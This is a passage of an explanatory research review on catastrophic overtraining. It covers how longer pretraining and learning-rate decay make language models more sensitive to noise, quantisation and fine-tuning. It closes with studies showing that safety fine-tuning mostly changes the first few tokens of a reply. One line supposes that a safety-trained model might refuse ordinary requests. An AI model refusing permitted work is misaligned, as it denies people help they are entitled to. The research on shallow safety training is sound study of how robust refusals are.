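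No one has shown that tokens per parameter determines when the decline begins, so 16.5 trillion tokens is only a rough guide. Still, it makes the 7-billion-parameter results weak evidence that the pretraining lengths now in use avoid the decline. Qwen3-8B is already past the tokens-per-parameter ratio at which OLMo-1B declined.

### Adding noise to small models

To separate the effect of token count from that of position in the learning-rate schedule, Springer and colleagues pretrained models from scratch with 15, 30 or 90 million parameters, excluding vocabulary embeddings. They trained a separate model of each size on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of web text from the C4 dataset. Each run had its own complete schedule, with the learning rate falling smoothly to zero by the end. The runs ranged from 44 to more than 8,500 tokens per parameter, so all the models were overtrained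 by the 2022 estimate.

Their simplest modification involved no training at all. They added random noise to the weights:

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance γ²Σ.

Here θ is all the model's weights, γ sets the strength of the noise, and Σ describes how widely the weights in each layer varied before pretraining. Scaling the noise by Σ adjusts it to each layer. Because Σ comes from the untrained model, models pretrained on 4 billion and 128 billion tokens get noise of the same size.

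The researchers then measured perplexity on web text the models had not seen, before and after adding the noise. At every noise strength, perplexity rose more in models with more pretraining. The researchers call this progressive sensitivity.

Progressive sensitivity does not have to make the final model worse, because longer pretraining also gives it a better starting point. The perplexity after a modification is the base perplexity plus the damage:

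perplexity after = base perplexity + damage.

As pretraining continues, the base perplexity falls quickly at first and then slowly, while the damage keeps rising. The invented figures below show how the two combine.

| Pretraining tokens | Base perplexity | Damage from strong noise | Perplexity after strong noise | Damage from weak noise | Perplexity after weak noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30 | 1 | 31 | 0.25 | 30.25 |
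| 16 billion | 27 | 2 | 29 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| 32 billion | 25 | 3 | 28 | 0.75 | 25.75 |
| 64 billion | 24 | 5 | 29 | 1.25 | 25.25 |
| 128 billion | 23.5 | 8 | 31.5 | 2 | 25.5 |

With strong noise, the model pretrained on 32 billion tokens does best. Doubling its pretraining lowers the base perplexity by 1 but raises the damage from the noise by 2. The curve of perplexity after noise is therefore U-shaped, and Springer and colleagues call its lowest point the inflection point. With weak noise, the curve is shallower and reaches its lowest point later, at 64 billion tokens.

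The measured curves had the same shape, and stronger noise also made the decline start earlier. A researcher who makes only a small change to a model may therefore see no decline at any budget tested, even though the model keeps getting more sensitive. This is another possible reason the 7-billion-parameter models looked unharmed.

### Fine-tuning the small models

Fine-tuning moves the weights in chosen directions, so its effects could differ considerably from those of random noise. Springer and colleagues tested fine-tuning on ten small datasets: eight classification or question-answering tasks, one set of school mathematics problems and one of Python code. They measured perplexity on the new task to see how well the model had learned it and perplexity on web text to see how much it had forgotten. They preferred perplexity to accuracy because it is less noisy in models this small.

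They first used the same learning rates for every checkpoint. A late checkpoint might still have been damaged more only because its weights moved further, so they measured the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning. This distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining. The heavily pretrained models were damaged more even though their weights had moved about as far as those of the others.

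At a fixed learning rate, forgetting again increased with every increase in pretraining tokens. At the higher learning rates, perplexity on web text fell and then rose as pretraining tokens increased. Perplexity on the fine-tuning task followed the same pattern for some tasks.

In practice, a developer would tune the learning rate for each model. When Springer and colleagues did this for the 30-million-parameter model, choosing the rate that performed best on the new task, the decline disappeared in some cases but not others. The table lists the six datasets in the paper's main text.

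| New task | Did heavy pretraining worsen the new task? | Did it worsen web text after fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | not reported | yes |
| Python code (StarCoder) | not reported | yes |
| Film reviews, good or bad (MR) | not reported | yes |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | yes | yes |
| What kind of answer a question needs (TREC) | yes | not reported |
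| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | not reported | not reported |

Forgetting occurred on four of the six tasks, and performance on the new task itself was worse on two, both classification tasks.

### How the best learning rate changes

Whether tuning the learning rate can prevent fine-tuning from damaging a heavily pretrained model depends on how fast the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If, as a rough rule, the damage equals the model's sensitivity times the square of the learning rate, then halving the learning rate offsets a fourfold rise in sensitivity between two checkpoints. This works only if the later checkpoint still learns the new task well at half the learning rate.

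Springer and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- *The best rate stays the same.* The late checkpoint needs steps as large as the early one did, so rising sensitivity does its full damage. Past some budget, both the new task and the old abilities get worse.
- *The best rate falls slowly.* Smaller steps offset some of the damage. The new task can keep improving with more pretraining while the old abilities get worse.
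- *The best rate falls quickly.* Smaller steps offset all of the extra damage, and both keep improving.

These hypothetical curves help us interpret the results. The mathematics, code and film-review results fit the curve that falls slowly, because only the old abilities got worse.

Checkpoints fine-tuned at different learning rates are hard to compare because each may have learned a different amount. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) held the amount of learning constant in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each at many learning rates. Among the runs that reached a given loss on the new task, they picked the one that had forgotten least.

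The 60-million-parameter models, trained with a standard optimiser, still became more sensitive as pretraining increased from 12 to 192 billion tokens. Further pretraining lowered the base model's loss, but the models forgot more when fine-tuned on code, music or mathematics data, even at the learning rate that minimised forgetting. A poor choice of learning rate therefore cannot explain the effect in these models. Rounding the weights to four bits also did much more harm after long pretraining. These results repeat the earlier finding with better controls, but the two papers share several authors, so the repeat is not independent.

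### A network simple enough to analyse exactly

Springer and colleagues also proved that the pattern arises in a simple two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two *d* × *d* matrices, W₁ and W₂. Pretraining teaches the network to reproduce a fixed matrix A. This matrix can be split into *d* separate patterns, here called features, each with a strength σ (its singular value).

When training starts from very small weights, the network learns features one at a time, strongest first. With longer pretraining, it therefore learns more features, each weaker than the last. The loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the features not yet learned, so learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ².

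Now add independent noise with standard deviation γ to every entry of both matrices. Call the noise Z₁ and Z₂. The network becomes

(W₁ + Z₁)(W₂ + Z₂) = W₁W₂ + Z₁W₂ + W₁Z₂ + Z₁Z₂.

W₁W₂ is the original network. Z₁Z₂ adds the same expected error whatever the network has learned, so it does not affect the comparison. Z₁W₂ and W₁Z₂ do, because there the learned weights multiply the noise. If the two matrices are balanced, each holds √σ of a feature with strength σ, and each of these two terms then adds *d*γ²σ to the expected loss. Learning the feature therefore changes the loss of the noisy network by

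2*d*γ²σ − σ² = (2*d*γ² − σ)σ.

A negative result, which occurs when σ is greater than 2*d*γ², means that the feature was worth learning. As σ shrinks, the benefit falls with its square but the harm falls only in proportion to it, so learning a weak enough feature always does more harm than good. The harm is smallest when the matrices hold equal amounts of the feature. If they hold amounts *a* and *b*, with *ab* = σ, the harm is *d*γ²(*a*² + *b*²), which is never less than 2*d*γ²σ.

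Take *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05. Then γ² = 0.0025 and 2*d*γ² = 0.5.

| Strength of the new feature, σ | Benefit, σ² | Cost of added sensitivity, 0.5σ | Change in the noisy network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.5 | −7.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | +0.06 |

All four features improve the network if nobody adds this noise. If someone is going to add it, pretraining should stop once the network has learned the feature of strength 1.

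The same formula limits how much the loss can rise. The most harmful feature has σ = 0.25 and adds only 0.0625 to the loss. Even if the other 98 features all had about that strength, together they would add about 6.1, while the first two had reduced the loss by 8. The fully trained network would be worse than it was at its best but still better than one that had learned nothing. If every feature were stronger than 0.5, the noisy network would never get worse. Catastrophic overtraining, which Springer and colleagues call inevitable in this setting, therefore happens only when the noise is strong enough compared with the weakest features.

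### When fine-tuning does the damage

For fine-tuning, the theory replaces the noise with a second task. The new task uses the same features as pretraining but at different strengths. A feature has strength *p* in pretraining and *f* in the new task.

If the network learned the feature in pretraining, fine-tuning moves it from *p* to *f*, which leaves an error of (*f* − *p*)² on the old task. If the network never learned the feature, both matrices are zero for it. Each matrix changes only in proportion to the other's value, so the feature stays at zero throughout fine-tuning, and the error on the old task is *p*². After fine-tuning, the network that learned the feature therefore does worse on the old task when (*f* − *p*)² exceeds *p*², which means *f* is more than twice *p* when both are positive.

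The formal theorem sets a stricter condition, that the new task needs each feature beyond the *r*-th at more than four times its pretraining strength. If this holds and nothing keeps the weights near their pretrained values, the old task is sure to get worse as the network learns those features. Springer and colleagues call such tasks misaligned, which here refers to a mismatch between tasks, not to an AI system's goals.

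If *p* = 1 and *f* = 5, the error on the old task after fine-tuning is 16 with the feature and 1 without it, so the extra pretraining was harmful. If *f* is only 1.5, the errors are 0.25 and 1, so the extra pretraining was still worthwhile.

In this theory, extra pretraining can only help on the new task. When *f* = 5, a network that has the feature learns the new task perfectly, while one that lacks it has an error of 25. The theorem concerns forgetting rather than failure to learn, so it could account for the loss of text ability after training on images, but not for the worse task scores on RTE and TREC.

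A developer can limit the forgetting by adding a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the pretrained network. The feature then settles at (*f* + λ*p*)/(1 + λ), which is 1.8 when *p* = 1, *f* = 5 and λ = 4. The error on the old task drops from 16 to 0.64, so the extra pretraining is worthwhile again, but the error on the new task rises from 0 to 10.24. More generally, Springer and colleagues proved that a stronger penalty can postpone the decline but always makes the network worse at the new task.

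Unlike this network, real language models can learn new features during fine-tuning, and a new task may require quite different features, not just the old ones at new strengths. Springer and colleagues did not check whether any of their real datasets meets the fourfold condition. Safety fine-tuning might well not meet it if refusing mostly means making more use of things the model already does readily. The theory shows that catastrophic overtraining can happen for a simple reason, but developers can't use it to predict whether a particular model will be affected.

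### Results from other researchers

Qi and colleagues ran the closest independent test. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 to 320 billion tokens, using a complete learning-rate schedule for each model. They then trained every model on the same additional 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, followed by supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 mathematics examples. They also trained the models with reinforcement learning, which Springer and colleagues had left for future work.

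The gains from more pretraining were small beyond 80 billion tokens. Qi and colleagues had each model answer every question 16 times and graded its most common answer. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on mathematics was 21.4% for the model pretrained on 80 billion tokens, 22.5% for 160 billion and 25.0% for 320 billion. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, accuracy was 31.0%, 31.6% and 29.9%. The share of the reasoning tasks that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 65.3% to 64.9% and then 62.6%.

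Models with more pretraining thus did slightly better on the skill they had practised and slightly worse on skills they had not. This looks more like forgetting than a failure to learn, and reinforcement learning did not remove it. But the differences are only 2 or 3 percentage points, and they appeared at 320 tokens per parameter, far sooner than in OLMo-1B. The long mathematics stage between pretraining and fine-tuning may have contributed, so these results only partly support Springer and colleagues.

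Other work shows that more pretraining can make a new skill much easier to learn. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fine-tunes three checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open model, on a reasoning task with numbered stages. The checkpoints had been pretrained on about 2.1, 21 and 210 billion tokens. The latest completed stage 24 with about a ninth of the computation the earliest needed. It reached stage 57 within the budget, while the other two stopped at stage 27.

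These results are consistent if pretraining helps fine-tuning at first and harms it only much later. The last Pythia checkpoint was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the ratio at which OLMo-1B got worse. The Pythia experiment also measured how fast the model learned, not what it forgot, so it could not have detected a rise in forgetting.

### What the experiments leave out about safety

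Anthropic-HH is the only dataset in the main experiments that developers made partly for safety. Springer and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models on instruction following and general ability, but did not report how many harmful or harmless requests the models refused. The OLMo-1B result therefore doesn't show whether safety training failed.

A lower AlpacaEval score also doesn't show that the late checkpoint learned less from the fine-tuning data. AlpacaEval measures answer quality, so a model that has forgotten facts or reasons less well will lose comparisons even if it learned the style and the refusals perfectly. A model that learned to be more cautious could also lose by refusing ordinary requests. The drop on ARC and similar tests makes forgetting the likelier explanation, but without refusal rates, the score doesn't show how much of the safety content the model learned.

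The experiments also stopped after one round of fine-tuning, so they did not test durability. Progressive sensitivity is a reason to expect late checkpoints to do worse, since a second change of the same size might disturb them more. But Springer and colleagues measured damage to the prediction of web text, which the models learned over billions of tokens of pretraining. Refusals come from a short period of later training and may depend on different weights, so they could be either more fragile or less.

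## Is the number of tokens the cause, or the learning-rate schedule?

A late checkpoint has usually trained on more tokens and reached a lower learning rate than an early one. Developers start pretraining with a high learning rate and lower it over time, often to nearly zero. If this decay makes a model easier to damage, a developer could prevent some of the harm by changing the schedule, without training on fewer tokens.

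Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that learning-rate decay is a large part of the cause. Token count probably still matters, because a longer run usually has a longer decay, which gives the model more time to reach a fragile state.

### Sharpness and the size of a step

Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Take a model with a single weight *w* and the loss

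L(*w*) = ½*hw*²,

which is lowest at *w* = 0. The number *h* is the curvature. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by ½ × *h* × 0.01. That is 0.05 if the curvature is 10 and 0.5 if it is 100, so the same weight change costs ten times as much when the curvature is ten times higher.

Curvature also limits how large a training step can be. Gradient descent, the basic training method, multiplies the slope, *hw*, by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weight. One step takes the weight from *w* to (1 − η*h*)*w*. The weight gets closer to the minimum only if the curvature *h* is below the stability threshold, 2/η. Above it, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight farther away than before.

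| Learning rate η | Threshold 2/η | One step at curvature 10 | One step at curvature 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | reaches the minimum | lands nine times as far away, on the other side |
| 0.01 | 200 | gets a tenth closer | reaches the minimum |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the model cannot stay in the sharper valley. Once the rate falls to 0.01, it can settle there.

A real model has billions of weights, and its loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. Researchers usually define sharpness as the highest curvature in any direction, though some use the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Springer and colleagues show that small random noise of strength λ raises the loss on average by ½λ² times that sum.

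A model could in principle stay in a flat region even when the threshold is high, but in practice sharpness tends to rise. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, describe the usual pattern at a constant learning rate: sharpness falls early in training, climbs until it reaches the threshold, then oscillates around it. Most language models use the optimiser Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. For Adam, the threshold on a correspondingly rescaled sharpness is

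(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the strength of weight decay and β₁ controls how much of the earlier steps carries over into the next. With a typical β₁ of 0.9, this is about 38/η, so halving the learning rate still doubles the threshold.

Developers shrink the learning rate because doing so lowers the pretraining loss. Large steps keep the weights bouncing between the walls of a valley of the loss landscape, and smaller steps let them settle towards the bottom.

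### What happens when the rate falls

Calculating a large model's sharpness exactly takes too much computation, so Kalra and colleagues estimated it by finding the smallest step size that raised the loss. In public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, sharpness dropped early, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pretraining run and another 50 billion tokens of midtraining. But the learning rate was falling almost the whole time, so we can't tell from these checkpoints how much of the rise came from more tokens and how much from the lower rate.

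Some developers use a schedule that does separate them. They hold the rate constant for most of pretraining and shrink it only near the end. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3-3B this way. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured three things in its checkpoints:

- *Sharpness.* They added random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed.
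- *Feature drift.* They fine-tuned each checkpoint for the same number of steps and compared the main patterns of activity in four layers before and after. The measure is an angle, which is zero if the patterns are identical.
- *Forgetting.* They recorded how far the fine-tuned model's scores on general tests fell below the base model's.

All three stayed roughly flat while the learning rate was constant, then jumped when it began to fall. By then SmolLM3 had trained on more tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B had when its fine-tuned performance began to decline, so a high ratio of tokens to parameters does not seem to be enough on its own. Sharpness also jumped when the learning rate began to fall in Apertus 8B, another open model with this kind of schedule.

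Rofin and colleagues call the evidence correlational, since they did not train a second SmolLM3 without learning-rate decay. Developers also often change the mix of text near the end of pretraining, which could contribute to the jump. Most of their experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their sharpness measure is very similar to the noise test that Springer and colleagues used to define progressive sensitivity. A rise in sharpness therefore shows when a model becomes sensitive to noise, but the forgetting results are needed to show that this matters for fine-tuning.

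### Runs that all end at zero

The small models that Springer and colleagues trained from scratch seem to contradict this account. Every run ended with a learning rate of zero, so a difference in the final learning rate cannot explain why the longer runs produced more sensitive models.

The length of the learning-rate decay might be the cause. These runs used a cosine schedule, which keeps the rate below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of the run. That is less than 1 billion tokens in the shortest run (4 billion tokens) and about 25 billion in the longest (128 billion). As the learning rate η approaches zero, the threshold 2/η rises without limit, and sharpness is then limited by how long the model trains at low rates. A longer run gives the model more time to become sharp.

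An experiment by Watts and colleagues supports this explanation. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens each, holding the learning rate constant and then decaying it to a tenth of its peak. Only the length of the decay varied. The shortest decay, 5% of the run, gave the best combination of learning and remembering after fine-tuning on code, although a 20% decay gave the lowest pretraining loss.

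More tokens may also have an effect of their own. In the linear network that Springer and colleagues analysed, every new feature the network learns makes it more sensitive to noise. In a real model, learning may increase sharpness while the learning rate limits how high it can go. This would fit both sets of results: SmolLM3 stayed at its limit until the learning rate fell, and the small models had more time to sharpen in longer runs. Repeating the small runs at a constant learning rate would test this directly. If the explanation is right, the models should stop getting more sensitive once they reach the limit.

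Sharpness may not account for all the damage either, because it describes the loss only very close to the current weights. When Springer and colleagues moved the weights farther, by adding strong noise or fine-tuning on news articles, the loss rose well above what the curvature predicted. Watts and colleagues, by contrast, found that the curvature usually overestimated the damage from fine-tuning on code. In both studies the predictions worked for small changes and failed for large ones, so sharpness is a better guide to the damage from gentle fine-tuning than from a long or aggressive run.

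### The same question about rounding

Developers often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. This changes the weights without training the model on new data, so any damage reflects only the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights.

Researchers first linked this damage to the number of pretraining tokens. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) gives a formula for the rise in loss:

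δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c),

where D is the number of pretraining tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits kept for each weight, and the other letters are positive constants. Damage grows with more tokens, shrinks with more parameters, and rises exponentially as bits are removed. Past some number of tokens, further pretraining makes the rounded model worse.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, challenged the idea that training on more tokens itself causes the harm. They tracked open models with up to 32 billion parameters over up to 15 trillion tokens of pretraining. Once the learning rate began to fall, the loss kept improving while the rounding error grew, largely regardless of how much data had been used. They also trained their own models on up to 100 billion tokens and found that other training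 settings could affect a model's robustness to rounding.

This is stronger evidence than SmolLM3 alone, because it covers more models and much larger ones. It doesn't show that fine-tuning follows the same pattern at 32 billion parameters, since fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that depend on the new data. But in the 60-million-parameter models of Watts and colleagues, shortening the learning-rate decay from 20% to 10% of the run reduced the damage from both rounding and fine-tuning.

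### Pretraining without the decay

If learning-rate decay makes a model fragile, leaving it out should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared a constant learning rate with three decay schedules, each ending at either zero or a tenth of the peak rate. They then fine-tuned every model on a general instruction dataset, choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each.

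They repeated the comparison with a midtraining stage, and again with the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, about 2,000 per parameter. For each measure, the table shows the difference between the constant-rate model's result and the best result from any schedule with decay.

| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Test average before, in points | Test average after, in points |
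|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with midtraining | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with midtraining | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with midtraining | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six comparisons, the constant-rate model had a higher loss before fine-tuning but performed better after it. The extra loss was substantial, since an increase of 0.127 raises perplexity by about 14%. The gains after fine-tuning were small, and the 0.3-point gain would mean little on its own, but they are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain them all.

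Yano and colleagues also found that learning-rate decay left the 1-billion-parameter models two to three times as sharp as the constant-rate model. Across the schedules, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71, but only a handful of models were compared. The scores combine what a model learned in fine-tuning with what it kept from pretraining, so they don't show which of the two improved.

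### Making the model flatter in other ways

A developer can also keep the learning-rate decay and train the model to tolerate changes to its weights. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small harmful change. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. Calculating the slope twice per step roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

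In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on web text by about 0.5 after pretraining with the standard optimiser and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, when both had learned the code equally well. SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. The SAM base models had similar or slightly worse loss, so SAM might simply have been a slower way to train, equivalent to stopping early. Watts and colleagues therefore compared models with the same pretraining loss, and those trained with SAM still forgot less.

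Using SAM only during the decay, the last 10% of the run, kept much of the benefit while adding only about 10% to the computation. Watts and colleagues then took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and gave it 50 billion tokens of midtraining with either SAM or the standard method. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored 42.9 on a set of general tests and the standard version scored 43.2. The SAM version then lost 31% less of its general ability after training on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. The paper's conclusion reports no such benefit after training on texts about music, although an earlier passage says all four datasets showed one. Rounding the weights to four bits did 40% less damage to the SAM version.

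A higher peak learning rate during pretraining also reduced forgetting in the small models. Forgetting kept decreasing as the rate rose to ten times the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss, so this method also makes the base model worse.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is a separate setting from learning-rate decay. Many developers set its strength to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different strengths, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. At 20 tokens per parameter, a strength of 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Pretraining loss was lowest at strengths between 0.5 and 1.0, so raising the strength above the usual 0.1 did little or no harm to pretraining loss.

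At 140 tokens per parameter, the stronger settings raised the pretraining loss from 2.609 at the usual strength to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Both still did better than the usual strength after fine-tuning, and 0.3 did best. Han and colleagues suggest that the best strength may fall further in longer runs. Their longest run had less than a tenth as many tokens per parameter as Yano and colleagues' longest run, so the benefit may not carry over to the heavily overtrained models now in use.

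Stronger weight decay probably doesn't help by lowering the stability threshold. At the peak learning rate (η) of 4 × 10⁻⁴ that Han and colleagues used for their OLMo-2 models, raising the weight-decay strength γ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowers the threshold, 2/η − γ, only from 4,999.9 to 4,999. They found that models trained with stronger weight decay separated different kinds of text more clearly in their internal activity and fitted their training data less closely. Either change could explain the benefit, but these findings are also correlational.

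### Smaller steps in fine-tuning

A developer who starts from someone else's base model cannot change how it was pretrained, but can still choose the learning rate for fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with about 1 billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates, and compared the runs at the same training loss. Higher rates led to more forgetting and more feature drift in all four models. According to Rofin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that smaller fine-tuning rates give a better balance between the new task and old abilities.

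The quadratic loss helps explain why. Suppose the slope is 1 and a step has size α. The loss falls by α − ½*h*α², while the model's internal features change roughly in proportion to α. The feature change for each unit of progress on the new task is then proportional to

1/(1 − *h*α/2).

With a curvature of 10, this is 1.1 for a step size of 0.02 and 2 for a step size of 0.1. It is also 2 with a curvature of 100 and a step size of 0.01. A sharper model therefore behaves like a flatter one fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, and Rofin and colleagues found the same in checkpoints of OLMo-1B. A lower fine-tuning learning rate can compensate for a sharper base model, but the model then needs more steps to learn the same amount.

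Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest learning rate that does not reduce performance on the new task. Their comparison used the loss on the training examples, so it does not show how the learning rate affects performance on new examples.

Mixing pretraining text into the new data is another way to protect old abilities. Kalra and colleagues measured how large a fine-tuning step OLMo-2 7B could take before its loss on pretraining text rose. When the new data was mostly mathematics, the limit was about a tenth of that for other kinds of text, and adding pretraining text raised it. They then trained the model on 1 billion tokens with different mixtures and learning rates. Mathematics scores improved most with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, but general knowledge got worse. A mixture with about 60% pretraining text and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ improved mathematics while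 preserving general knowledge.

### Plasticity, depth and safety

Researchers use "plasticity" in conflicting ways. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic, meaning they learn new things and forget old ones more readily. Han and colleagues call a model more plastic if it does better on a task after fine-tuning. A sharper model changes more with each training step, which is the opposite of "loss of plasticity," where a model fails to learn.

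Slower learning and greater forgetting may also have different causes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant apart from short warm-ups, and their models still became slower to learn Vietnamese, so learning-rate decay cannot explain that result. A model with very long pretraining could therefore learn more slowly because of the number of tokens it has seen, and forget more because its learning rate decayed at the end of pretraining.

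Sharper checkpoints showed more feature drift after the same fine-tuning, so greater sharpness could even make safety training deeper. But a developer who lowers the fine-tuning learning rate to protect general abilities may get safety training that changes the model less. Neither result shows how long the refusals would last.

Of the studies that changed the learning rate, weight decay or optimiser, only the one by Han and colleagues included a safety test. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then gave it 100 harmful requests. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. They report that stronger weight decay during pretraining also improved results on this test. The test contained no harmless requests, so it could not detect over-refusal. It also came straight after safety training, so it measured how well the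 models had learned safe behaviour but not how durable that behaviour was.

Researchers could use SmolLM3's public checkpoints to test how durable safety training is. They could give the same safety training to a checkpoint from just before the learning-rate decay and one from the end, then train both on harmless data and count the refusals each lost. The two checkpoints differ much more in sharpness than in the number of tokens they were trained on.

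## How deep does safety fine-tuning reach?

In the chat models that researchers have compared with their base versions, safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so by that measure it is shallow. Its effect inside the network is less clear and depends on how the developer trains the model to refuse. Hardly anyone has measured depth after different lengths of pretraining, so existing studies don't show whether longer pretraining makes safety fine-tuning shallower.

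### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a few good examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Meta model on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its replies as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time.

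The safety results were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples paired a toxic or malicious request with a reply that refused some or all of it. The model replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it failed more often when the intent was implicit. Ten prompts are too few to prove much. Still, the model may have learned how to refuse faster than it learned to recognize which requests to refuse.

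*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) compares a chat model with its base model token by token. The chat model answered each question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the base model ranked the possible next tokens, given the same question and the reply so far. For Llama-2-7B, over 1,000 test questions, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Many of the others were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two models also disagreed less as the reply went on.

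These percentages understate the effect of post-training because the base model always predicts from text that the chat model has already written. After "I'm sorry, but I cannot", almost any good text predictor will continue the refusal, so a handful of changed tokens can determine the rest of the reply.

### Making the hypothesis measurable

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that the hypothesis holds for style but not for skill. They fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, and accuracy kept rising as a power of that number. In mathematics and multi-step questions, the models learned the right format from about 100 examples, but their reasoning continued to improve long after that.

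The way researchers score replies can hide this difference. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the same replies side by side, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84% of the time. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". They did not include a safety task, but a model may similarly learn the wording of a refusal from very few examples and need many more to judge which requests to refuse.

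Part of the dispute is about words, since nobody had defined "superficial". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial whatever a model can gain when only its output layer changes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a more general definition, based on the length of a computer program. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity of the task is

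C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use the model.

The program may contain training examples, extra weights or a prompt, and every bit of them counts towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

For some tasks the programs were very short. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics. The best scores on following detailed instructions took about 10 million bits. The researchers also compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at three stages. With random weights, it never got above 1.1% in mathematics. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits added almost nothing. So pretraining made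 a good score possible, and after post-training a much shorter program was enough to reach it, although the post-training data included problems from the same mathematics collection. All these lengths are upper limits, because someone might find a shorter program.

### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, applied the token-by-token comparison to harmful requests. (This is not the group that ran the EvoLM experiments.) They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and measured how differently the safety-trained model and its base version would continue that answer at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

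D = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree exactly.

To simplify the calculation, suppose that at each position a model can only turn towards a refusal or continue the harmful answer. The probabilities here are invented.

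| Position in the harmful answer | Base model turns to refusal | Safety-trained model turns to refusal | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 2.16 |
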